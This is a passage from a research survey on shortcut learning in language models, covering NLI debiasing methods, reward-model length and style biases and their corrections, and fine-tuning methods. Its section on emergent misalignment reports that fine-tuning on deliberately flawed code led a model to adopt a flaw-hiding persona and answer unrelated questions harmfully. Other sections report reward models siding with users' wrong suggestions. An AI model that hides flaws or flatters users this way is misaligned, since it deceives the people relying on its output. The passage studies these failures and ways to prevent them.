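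This happens because of how the methods change the loss. In plain training, the first shortcut gives the right label for so many examples that the model has little error left to reduce by learning the second. Reweighting and product of experts shift the training signal to examples the first shortcut does not solve. The second shortcut still predicts the label on those examples, and when the task is hard, it is by far the easiest feature to learn.

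Ravichander and colleagues then removed the second shortcut from the data, so the model could learn only the task itself. Accuracy without shortcuts clearly improved on just one task, comparing first numbers, where it rose from 86.7% to about 95% with both reweighting and product of experts. The model stayed at chance on divisibility and pronouns, which it apparently could not learn.

Their shortcuts are stronger and cleaner than most natural ones, and real datasets contain more than two shortcuts, so the near-total switch in some rows is probably an extreme case. A model may also switch less when its training targets no particular shortcut. When Utama and colleagues used a weak model to find the shortcut examples, accuracy rose on all four of the other inference datasets they tried.

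*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a two-stage method that aims to reduce reliance on several unknown shortcuts at once. It is based on the observation that models tend to be overconfident when they use a shortcut.

1. Train a source model with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared difference between its probabilities and the correct label. This is meant to make it less overconfident.
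2. Train a target model of the same design on the correct labels and on the source model's softened probabilities. During training, hide a random 10 to 20% of the positions in the target model's attention weights, so that it cannot depend on a few words. An extra loss keeps its attention on the remaining positions close to the source model's.

A final step calibrates the target model's probabilities. With BERT, HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.7%, while MNLI accuracy fell by a point on the training genres and rose slightly on the others. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on non-paraphrases but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on paraphrases. The average of the two rose by 8 points, so answering "paraphrase" less often doesn't fully explain the gain.

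MiMu scored 1.5 points higher than reweighting on HANS, but Zhao and colleagues took the reweighting score from earlier work and trained their own models for 20 passes over the training data. The longer training could explain the difference.

The text experiments also do not test MiMu's main purpose, handling separate shortcuts, because HANS and PAWS both target word overlap. Only the image experiments involve separate shortcuts, and accuracy there rose from 74.2% to 78.7% on photos with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. It remains unknown whether MiMu would keep a text classifier from switching between word overlap and negation as shortcuts.

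### Better models, longer training and balanced groups

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models with plain cross-entropy for 20 passes and chose the pass with the highest in-distribution accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent. The PAWS scores are for models trained on Quora Question Pairs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
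| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained for three passes averaged about 57% on HANS, so longer training may add about 5 points. Switching to RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text, adds about 12 points.

Liu and colleagues compared this switch directly with the training methods. Plain RoBERTa-base scored 72.0% on HANS, while BERT-base scored 71.0% with product of experts and 69.2% with reweighting. RoBERTa-base's lead on HANS could be due to chance, but it also scored more than 3 points higher on MNLI than either BERT-base model.

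This argument is strong against the methods of 2019 but weaker against later ones. BERT-base reached 75.6% on HANS with InterpoLL, which mixes the vectors of easy and difficult examples. On PAWS, better pretraining hardly helps, while InterpoLL raised BERT-base to 56.9%. A developer can also combine better pretraining with a method for reducing shortcut reliance, since the weighting method of Korakakis and Vlachos improved RoBERTa-large too.

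Better pretraining seems to help by letting a model learn more from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap in MNLI, compared with 261 in the original HANS paper, perhaps because they processed the text differently. When they deleted 6.4% of the training data, starting with the non-entailed pairs that had the most overlap, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did no harm.

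The same explanation fits PAWS. Quora has only 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, and the pattern is harder to learn than the one in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with 12,000 examples.

Longer training helps for a related reason. The loss on examples that conflict with the shortcut takes more than 15 passes through the training data to approach zero. But longer training does not combine well with reweighting, because example weights lose their effect as training continues.

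Adding other datasets also helps a model learn from rare examples. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase datasets, its HANS accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, though RoBERTa-base did not improve. Adding inference datasets to Quora training raised both models' PAWS accuracy by about 9 points. BERT's gain nearly disappeared when the researchers deleted 228 non-paraphrase pairs with full word overlap from the Quora data.

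None of these alternatives requires a bias-only model or knowledge of the shortcut. The first requires a better pretrained model, which may be larger or may not exist yet. Training for 10 to 20 passes takes several times as much computation and requires a way to decide when to stop. Joint training requires labelled data for related tasks.

Balancing groups is even simpler. Idrissi and colleagues either sampled all groups equally often or discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

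| Training | Group labels for training data | MNLI | CivilComments | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Equal sampling of labels | No | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding down to equal groups | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

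On CivilComments, both kinds of group balancing matched group DRO, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often matched Just Train Twice. Discarding examples was about seven times as fast as group DRO. Without regularization, it lost only 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3. This fits the earlier finding that removing examples still works where reweighting them loses its effect. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce worst-group error for maximum-margin classifiers when the data is heavy-tailed.

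MNLI is the exception. Only about 7% of its examples contain a negation word, and equalising the six groups leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing so much data is too drastic for such a mild shortcut, while group DRO raises a group's weight only as far as its loss requires. Balancing also needs a group label for every training example, unlike product of experts and Just Train Twice.

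### What should count as a shortcut

These comparisons assume that everyone agrees on which features a model should not rely on. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with a positive label, but it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. To test language understanding, a dataset should therefore make every label equally likely given any one word.

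They show that people will almost never produce such a dataset. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer draws from balanced examples. When an example combines "amazing" with a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws a new one. The share of positive labels among examples with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is zero and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't change this share.

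Their statistical test uses

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n occurrences of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. If a word occurs with one label 36% of the time, z is 0.6 for 100 occurrences and 5.7 for 10,000. The second value is significant even after correcting for the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary.

By this test, SNLI has far more biased words than earlier studies listed, including "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" for entailment. When Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, strongly biased words raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 points on average, compared with words that had little bias.

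Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough, while balancing everything is too much. For example, a training set could have four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data passes Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good" as positive.

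Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it can also remove the information needed for the task. In the exclusive-or function, for example, the label is 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1. The pair determines the label, which can't be predicted from either digit alone. If every pair also has to occur equally often with both labels, there is nothing left to learn. The same is true of a text dataset in which every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text.

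Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader without further information should assume so, but a model would not learn this from a perfectly balanced dataset. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalization, but they object to the goal of removing all of them.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "spurious" to mean different things. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates the statistical requirement that a word should not predict the label from the causal requirement that changing an irrelevant word should not change the prediction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features by how likely they are to be necessary and how likely they are to be sufficient for the label.

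- **Probability of necessity.** Take an example that has the feature and the label, and change the feature. This is the probability that the correct label changes.
- **Probability of sufficiency.** Take an example that has neither, and add the feature. This is the probability that the correct label becomes the one in question.

Shortcuts have a low probability of sufficiency. The director's name in a film review also has a low probability of necessity, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the sentiment unchanged. Such a feature is irrelevant, so a model can safely ignore it. Negation and word overlap in NLI, however, are often necessary for the label, though not sufficient.

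The following table illustrates this for negation. The premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer at noon", and each cell gives the correct label for one hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | … the lawyer | … the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited … | Entailment | Neutral |
| The doctor did not visit … | Contradiction | Neutral |

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it detects a negation is wrong about the judge. But if training hides negation from the classification head, the model has to give the same answer for both hypotheses about the lawyer, so it gets at most one right. Its best prediction is a probability of one half for each label, and the loss on these two pairs cannot fall below 0.69.

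Methods that suppress a feature fail when the task depends on that feature, as it does with negation. An adversary that completely removed negation would make the task impossible. A loss that penalises the model for changing its prediction when "not" is masked would penalise correct predictions. Product of experts, reweighting and group balancing leave the feature in the input, so the model can still learn how negation combines with the rest of the sentence.

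Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large by repeatedly deleting the directions in its vectors that reveal a feature. When they removed most of the information about word overlap, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap dropped sharply. When they removed information about an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly changed. Kumar and colleagues showed that such deletions can also destroy features correlated with the one being removed. That is less likely to explain Joshi and colleagues' result, because they used data in which the feature and the label were independent.

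The distinction may also explain why overlap often becomes easier for a probe to detect in a model trained not to rely on it. A model that has learned to interpret "not good" must represent "not" in some form, so a probe can still find it. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, compression for overlap was 3.5 after plain training and between 3.6 and 4.2 after balancing, product of experts or the debiased focal loss. Compression for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2 with balancing but barely changed with the other two methods.

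Balancing the data does not make a model perform equally well on all groups when the feature is necessary for predicting the label. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in training. Entailment with high overlap often depends on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while entailment with low overlap tends to require world knowledge. A model needs enough examples of each kind, and reweighting the existing data cannot add them.

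The same problem affects the tests. Changing the label in HANS while keeping overlap fixed required varying the grammar, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared the non-entailed pairs in HANS with non-entailed pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. BERT got 12.9% of the HANS pairs and 82.5% of the MNLI pairs right, and RoBERTa-large got 56.2% and 93.6%. Passives like those in HANS are rare in MNLI, which may be why none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

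## Reward models and large language models, 2023 to 2026

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to decide which answers the language model should learn to give. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, it scores some answers wrongly, and the language model learns to produce whatever feature earns the reward.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and length as a shortcut

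A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a head that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. This makes it a classifier over pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the two rewards into a probability:

p(y⁺ is better than y⁻) = σ(m), with m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

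Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and m is the margin. The loss, −log σ(m), is binary cross-entropy, and gradient descent raises each pair's margin with weight 1 − σ(m).

Suppose people chose the longer answer in four of every five pairs. A reward model that scores both answers equally gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.5, so each of the four pairs that fit the shortcut pushes the weight on length up by 0.5, and the pair that conflicts with it pushes the weight down by 0.5. A model that uses only length ends up with a margin of 1.39 in favor of the longer answer, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. Its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50 even though it ignores the content.

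RM-Bench, a test for reward models, serves much the same purpose as HANS. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part of the test, and the worse answer does in the hard part. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, as a reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The model scored 91.3% on the easy part and 41.3% on the hard part, below the 50% expected from guessing.

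### Adding a length expert

Product of experts needs little change to work with reward models. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen et al., 2023) trains the reward model alongside a second model, the length expert, which is meant to capture length. The loss becomes −log σ(m + b), where m is the reward model's margin and b is the length expert's margin. The developer again drops the length expert after training.

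In the example with five pairs, a length expert that has learned the shortcut gives the longer answer a margin of 1.39. A main model that scores both answers equally then gets a push of 0.20 from each of the four consistent pairs and 0.80 from the conflicting one. These pushes cancel exactly for length, so training does not teach the main model the shortcut.

Like the original, the method assumes that the developer can name the shortcut and that the shortcut is independent of the rest of the answer once the label is known. The independence assumption is doubtful for length, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

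In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared this method with their own on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. To test these models for length bias, they first repeated or padded the text of a step without changing its meaning. The longer versions tended to get higher rewards. They then had three language models write 16 solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. The table gives the chosen solutions' percentage accuracy and average length over two sets of math problems.

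| Solutions written by | Original reward model | With length expert | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.9 / 440 | 59.2 / 369 | 61.5 / 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2 / 445 | 46.3 / 391 | 49.3 / 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8 / 350 | 43.9 / 320 | 45.9 / 276 |

The length expert led to shorter solutions in all three cases but improved accuracy in only one.

CoLD drops the rule that the bias-only model disappears after training. It trains a bias estimator b jointly with the reward model r, with penalties that push r towards zero correlation with length and b towards a strong one. At test time, the score of a step is

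r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length,

where c and α are constants. A plain length penalty reached only 58.2% with Llama-3-70B, so the estimator seems to matter. But the first two terms equal σ(b) · (r − c), which means that a higher estimate of bias lowers the score only when r is below c. The formula is therefore hard to interpret as simply subtracting the bias.

### Weighting preference pairs by how they react to edits

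DynaCF is a reweighting method. Before training, rule-based edits produce several versions of each chosen answer with the same content but a plainer style. The edits remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition and neutralize confident phrasing. Each edited version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. The minimum is higher for math and code, where the edited version must also keep every number. During training, three calculations at each step determine the weights.

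1. Compute the margin m for the original pair and the margin m′ with each edited version in place of the chosen answer.
2. Average the changes |m − m′|, and add a penalty for the share of edited versions with a negative m′, which means that the rejected answer now scores higher. The sum is the sensitivity s.
3. Multiply the pair's loss by 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger.

If removing the headings lowers a pair's margin from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight is 0.6. If the margin falls to 0.5 instead, the weight is 0.1.

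On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 41.3% to 50.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so Qwen3-4B improved from below chance to chance level. Scores on the easy part changed by at most 0.2 points. Training took about 12% more computation.

Like earlier reweighting, DynaCF requires the developer to know which surface features to edit. It measures how much the main model relies on the shortcut, which changes during training, instead of using a separate bias-only model. Liu and colleagues obtained an overall RM-Bench score of 73.1% when they updated the weights throughout training, compared with 69.0% for plain training and 66.4% when they computed the weights once, before training.

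The penalty in DynaCF's second step applies whenever the edited answer scores below the rejected one, even if the original answer already did. As a side effect, DynaCF can reduce the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Many of these pairs are shortcut-conflicting, and older methods would give them more weight.

Reward models can also be trained on counterfactual pairs, as researchers did earlier with edited NLI examples. Srivastava and colleagues took this approach with Crome (2025). *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome as data augmentation that separates quality from style. The DynaCF experiments included a simple version of this training, with the edited answers also used as extra chosen answers. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when the extra pairs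 had more weight. Those edits changed only the style, so the result is little evidence about pairs in which the style stays the same and the quality changes.

All of these methods require someone to name the shortcut. Ng and colleagues proved that this isn't always necessary if several people label the data and each person's preferences depend on only some features of an answer. Under further assumptions, including that rewards are linear in the underlying features, a model can recover the features that all the labelers share. These shared features are the legitimate ones only if every labeler values all the legitimate features and no shortcut appeals to everyone. If every labeler prefers longer answers, for example, the method can't distinguish length from quality.

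### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute, so some methods correct its output or its internal activations instead. A length penalty subtracts a small constant from the reward for every character in the answer. Huang and colleagues proposed using locally weighted regression to fit a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers, then subtracting the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward.

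Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with a method that edits individual neurons. On 500 preference examples, they correlated each neuron's activation with five style features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. At test time, they fixed the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activations. The table shows the accuracy of two reward models on RM-Bench, in percent.

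| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Locally weighted regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Fixed neurons | 86.2 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

Locally weighted regression reversed the bias of FsfairX, which then did 20 points better when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Fixing neurons avoided this trade-off, largely because it changed so little, but it had a clearer effect on language models trained with the rewards. When GRM labeled the training data for Llama-3-8B, the fix raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.5% to 41.9% without making its answers shorter.

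In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong, and found several biases in each. The oldest model preferred long answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise judge correctly, they favored the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

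They corrected some of these biases by editing the vector h that the reward head receives.

1. Collect answers with and without the feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same problem.
2. Subtract the average vector of one group from that of the other, and scale the result to length one. Call it p.
3. Replace h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that points along p.

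If the reward head is linear, this subtracts a fixed multiple of p · h, the measured strength of the feature, from every reward. Like adversarial training, the method assumes that the task doesn't require the removed feature. But it needs no retraining, and it doesn't matter whether a non-linear classifier could still find the feature, because a linear head couldn't use it.

The correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest model, while average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also reduced the bias against hedged answers and, in three models, the bias towards answers in a certain position. It did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

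### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the usual tests can't detect this. They tested locally weighted regression and the probe-based correction on five reward models used to choose the best of several answers to each prompt. The regression succeeded by the usual measure, cutting the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

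That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation ended up negative for the four strongest reward models, so they now favored shorter answers. For three of the four, it was stronger than the original correlation. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the correlation ended up positive for all five models, and for the same four it was larger than before.

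The two measures can give different results. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference to the reward within either prompt, but the pooled correlation is strongly positive because the second prompt has longer answers and higher rewards. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero, but makes the reward for the longer answer to each prompt 0.47 lower than the reward for the shorter one.

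The regression also had mixed effects on the quality of the chosen answers. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others. For one model, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points. The probe-based correction did better, improving the win rate for four of the five models. In the original tests by Fein and colleagues, it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The two papers have the same two lead authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

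Lamparth and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to see what training favors instead when a penalty removes the benefit of longer answers. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes answers more likely if they earn more reward than other answers to the same prompt, and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares results with no length penalty and with the largest penalty.

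| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = not at all) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The suggested explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. Shorter answers may also lower accuracy in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects from overconfidence.

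The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or went too far, even if the score uses the true reward. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning produces a model that gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant that limits how far training moves it. The effect of a reward therefore depends on which answers the original model tends to give. If its short answers are usually its confident ones, a length penalty also selects for confidence. With a different original model, the same penalty might do no harm.

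To check whether a correction has caused a shift to another bias, researchers can train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to choose among many answers, and then measure features other than the one the correction targeted. None of the 30 published studies of corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to rule out such a shift. Even a full report could miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

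In the artificial tasks with two shortcuts, training BERT against one similarly increased its reliance on the other. But a language model keeps changing the answers that its reward model has to judge, while a classifier's test set stays the same. This undermines an assumption behind HANS and similar tests, that a fixed challenge set can show whether a correction worked.

### Supervised and preference tuning with planted shortcuts

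Language models can also learn shortcuts from fine-tuning data without a reward model. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested whether the training loss affects this. They compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses cross-entropy to make the model reproduce a good answer word by word.
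- **DPO** applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. The reward of an answer is a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began.
- **KTO** uses a similar reward but labels single answers as good or bad, without pairing them.

The training data contained a planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first for the 10% data and then for the 90% data. In the question tasks, the model had to answer from a passage.

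| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Math, all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Questions, correct answers contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Questions, answers come from late in the passage | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
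| Questions, the chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |

Patterns in the wording of correct answers did almost no harm. The large losses came when the training data covered only a narrow part of the task. For example, when nearly every chosen answer was "no answer", supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points and DPO lost 2.5.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is more robust for math and supervised tuning is better for questions about a passage. Part of this difference may simply come from the training settings. DPO, a preference tuning method, made one pass through the data, while supervised tuning made three, with a learning rate about seven times as high. The models trained with DPO probably changed much less, so they had less opportunity to learn either the task or the shortcut.

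Like the earlier classifier experiments, the study uses planted shortcuts, but its models write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. It does not test any method for countering the shortcuts.

### Tuning only a few weights

Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension, the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

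It isn't clear whether fine-tuning with small updates, as in LoRA, helps against shortcuts. A model tuned this way can memorize fewer exceptions and stays closer to the pretrained model. But Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *EDGE*, citing earlier work on fairness, that a small update may also be too limited to steer the model away from a shortcut. They tuned RoBERTa on SNLI with LoRA and tested it on HANS. Plain training scored 64.5%, reweighting 65.0% and the learned mixin 63.8%. The gain from reweighting was much smaller than the gain of about 7 points that researchers had found with fully fine-tuned BERT models. However, the model and training data also differed, and there was no comparison with full fine-tuning.

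EDGE replaces the bias-only model with a second gradient. On each batch, it computes the ordinary gradient and another that multiplies each example's contribution by p^q, where p is the main model's probability for the correct label and q is a constant. This emphasizes easy examples: when q is 0.7, a pair that fits the shortcut and has a p of 0.90 keeps 93% of its gradient, while a pair that conflicts with the shortcut and has a p of 0.05 keeps 12%. EDGE treats the direction halfway between the two gradients as the useful one. It then takes the part of the second gradient perpendicular to this direction and subtracts a multiple of it from the ordinary gradient.

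EDGE still assumes that models learn shortcuts first, but it doesn't need a named shortcut or a second model. On a version of SNLI with a planted shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 77.4%. On HANS, it scored 65.2%, less than a point above plain training. Liu and colleagues also used LoRA to train their reward models, so LoRA itself doesn't prevent larger gains in other settings.

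### Broad misbehavior as a learned shortcut

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain it as shortcut learning. The training examples share both a task, writing code with security flaws, and a persona, someone who hides the flaws on purpose. Adopting the persona in general lowers the loss as much as learning the task does. Consistent with this, the misalignment did not appear when the same kind of code had a stated educational purpose.

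Product of experts and reweighting can't solve this problem, because they amplify exceptions, and there are none when every training example contains the persona. GRASP, a method by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, doesn't need exceptions but relies on two assumptions about the gradients. The first is that the persona's gradient points in the same direction in every example, while the gradients from a varied task point in many directions. The second is that the persona's gradient is larger, because the pretrained model gives such a persona low probability. The largest component of the weight change should then represent the persona. GRASP has three stages.

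1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. Split the change in each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition, and keep the two vectors u and v that define the largest one. They describe a direction in the layer's output and one in its input.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again. At every step, remove from each gradient g the part that lies along this component, replacing g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.

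This stops fine-tuning from strengthening the persona but doesn't change the pretrained weights, so the model keeps whatever it had already learned along that direction. Sun and Troitskii made the opposite choice and deleted the small components. Both choices may be right, since a persona in every example should have a larger effect than a cue in only some of them.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a coding model with 32 billion parameters produced misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions when only coherent answers counted, and 59.1% when all answers counted. With GRASP, both figures were zero over 800 answers. The GRASP model still learned the fine-tuning task, writing vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before fine-tuning. It therefore kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance and 97% of its gain over the original model.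 The best earlier method, which needs labels for the unwanted concept, had 0.5% misaligned answers and 84.8% task performance.

Two further experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, which fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The second used financial advice from Reddit, mostly in right-leaning posts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.40. Both fine-tuned versions gave worse financial advice than the original model, scoring 0.77 and 0.99 out of 5 compared with 1.69, so this dataset was a poor test of whether GRASP preserves useful learning.

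GRASP's assumptions also limit where it can work. If the task is simple, the largest component may belong to the task itself, and blocking it would remove what the developer wants the model to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the component before blocking it. They chose their three datasets because the assumptions seemed likely to hold in them.

### Averaging over edits at test time

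In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model unchanged and edit its input. For example, a language model that grades math solutions may have learned to agree with whatever opinion the user adds. For each solution, an editor writes one version of the input for every possible opinion, namely that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, and that the user is unsure. The model grades all three versions, and the final prediction is a weighted average. The user's actual opinion no longer affects the prediction because every input is graded with the same set of opinions.

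If the independence assumption of product of experts holds, the model's log-odds for a label are the sum of a part from the content and a part from the shortcut. Product of experts removes the shortcut's part during training, while this method averages over it after training.

Suppose the content gives log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 0.62. The shortcut adds or subtracts 2.94, as it would if each of its two values went with one label 95% of the time. The model then predicts 0.97 for one version and 0.08 for the other, which average 0.52. If the content gives log-odds of −0.5 instead, the average is 0.48. The averages rank the two examples correctly, but both are too close to one half. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights preserves the order.

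For the probabilities to be accurate as well, the weights must reflect how often each shortcut value occurs with the given content in the training data. The language model can estimate this from the probability it assigns to each edited text, if its fine-tuning also covered the input text. A selection procedure tests whether these estimates look reliable and uses equal weights if they don't.

They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong shortcut, then reversed the shortcut in the test data. In the second task, the models had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and gender was the shortcut. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

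| Task | What fine-tuning predicts | No correction | Averaging over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math grading | Input and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation | Input and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Math grading | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

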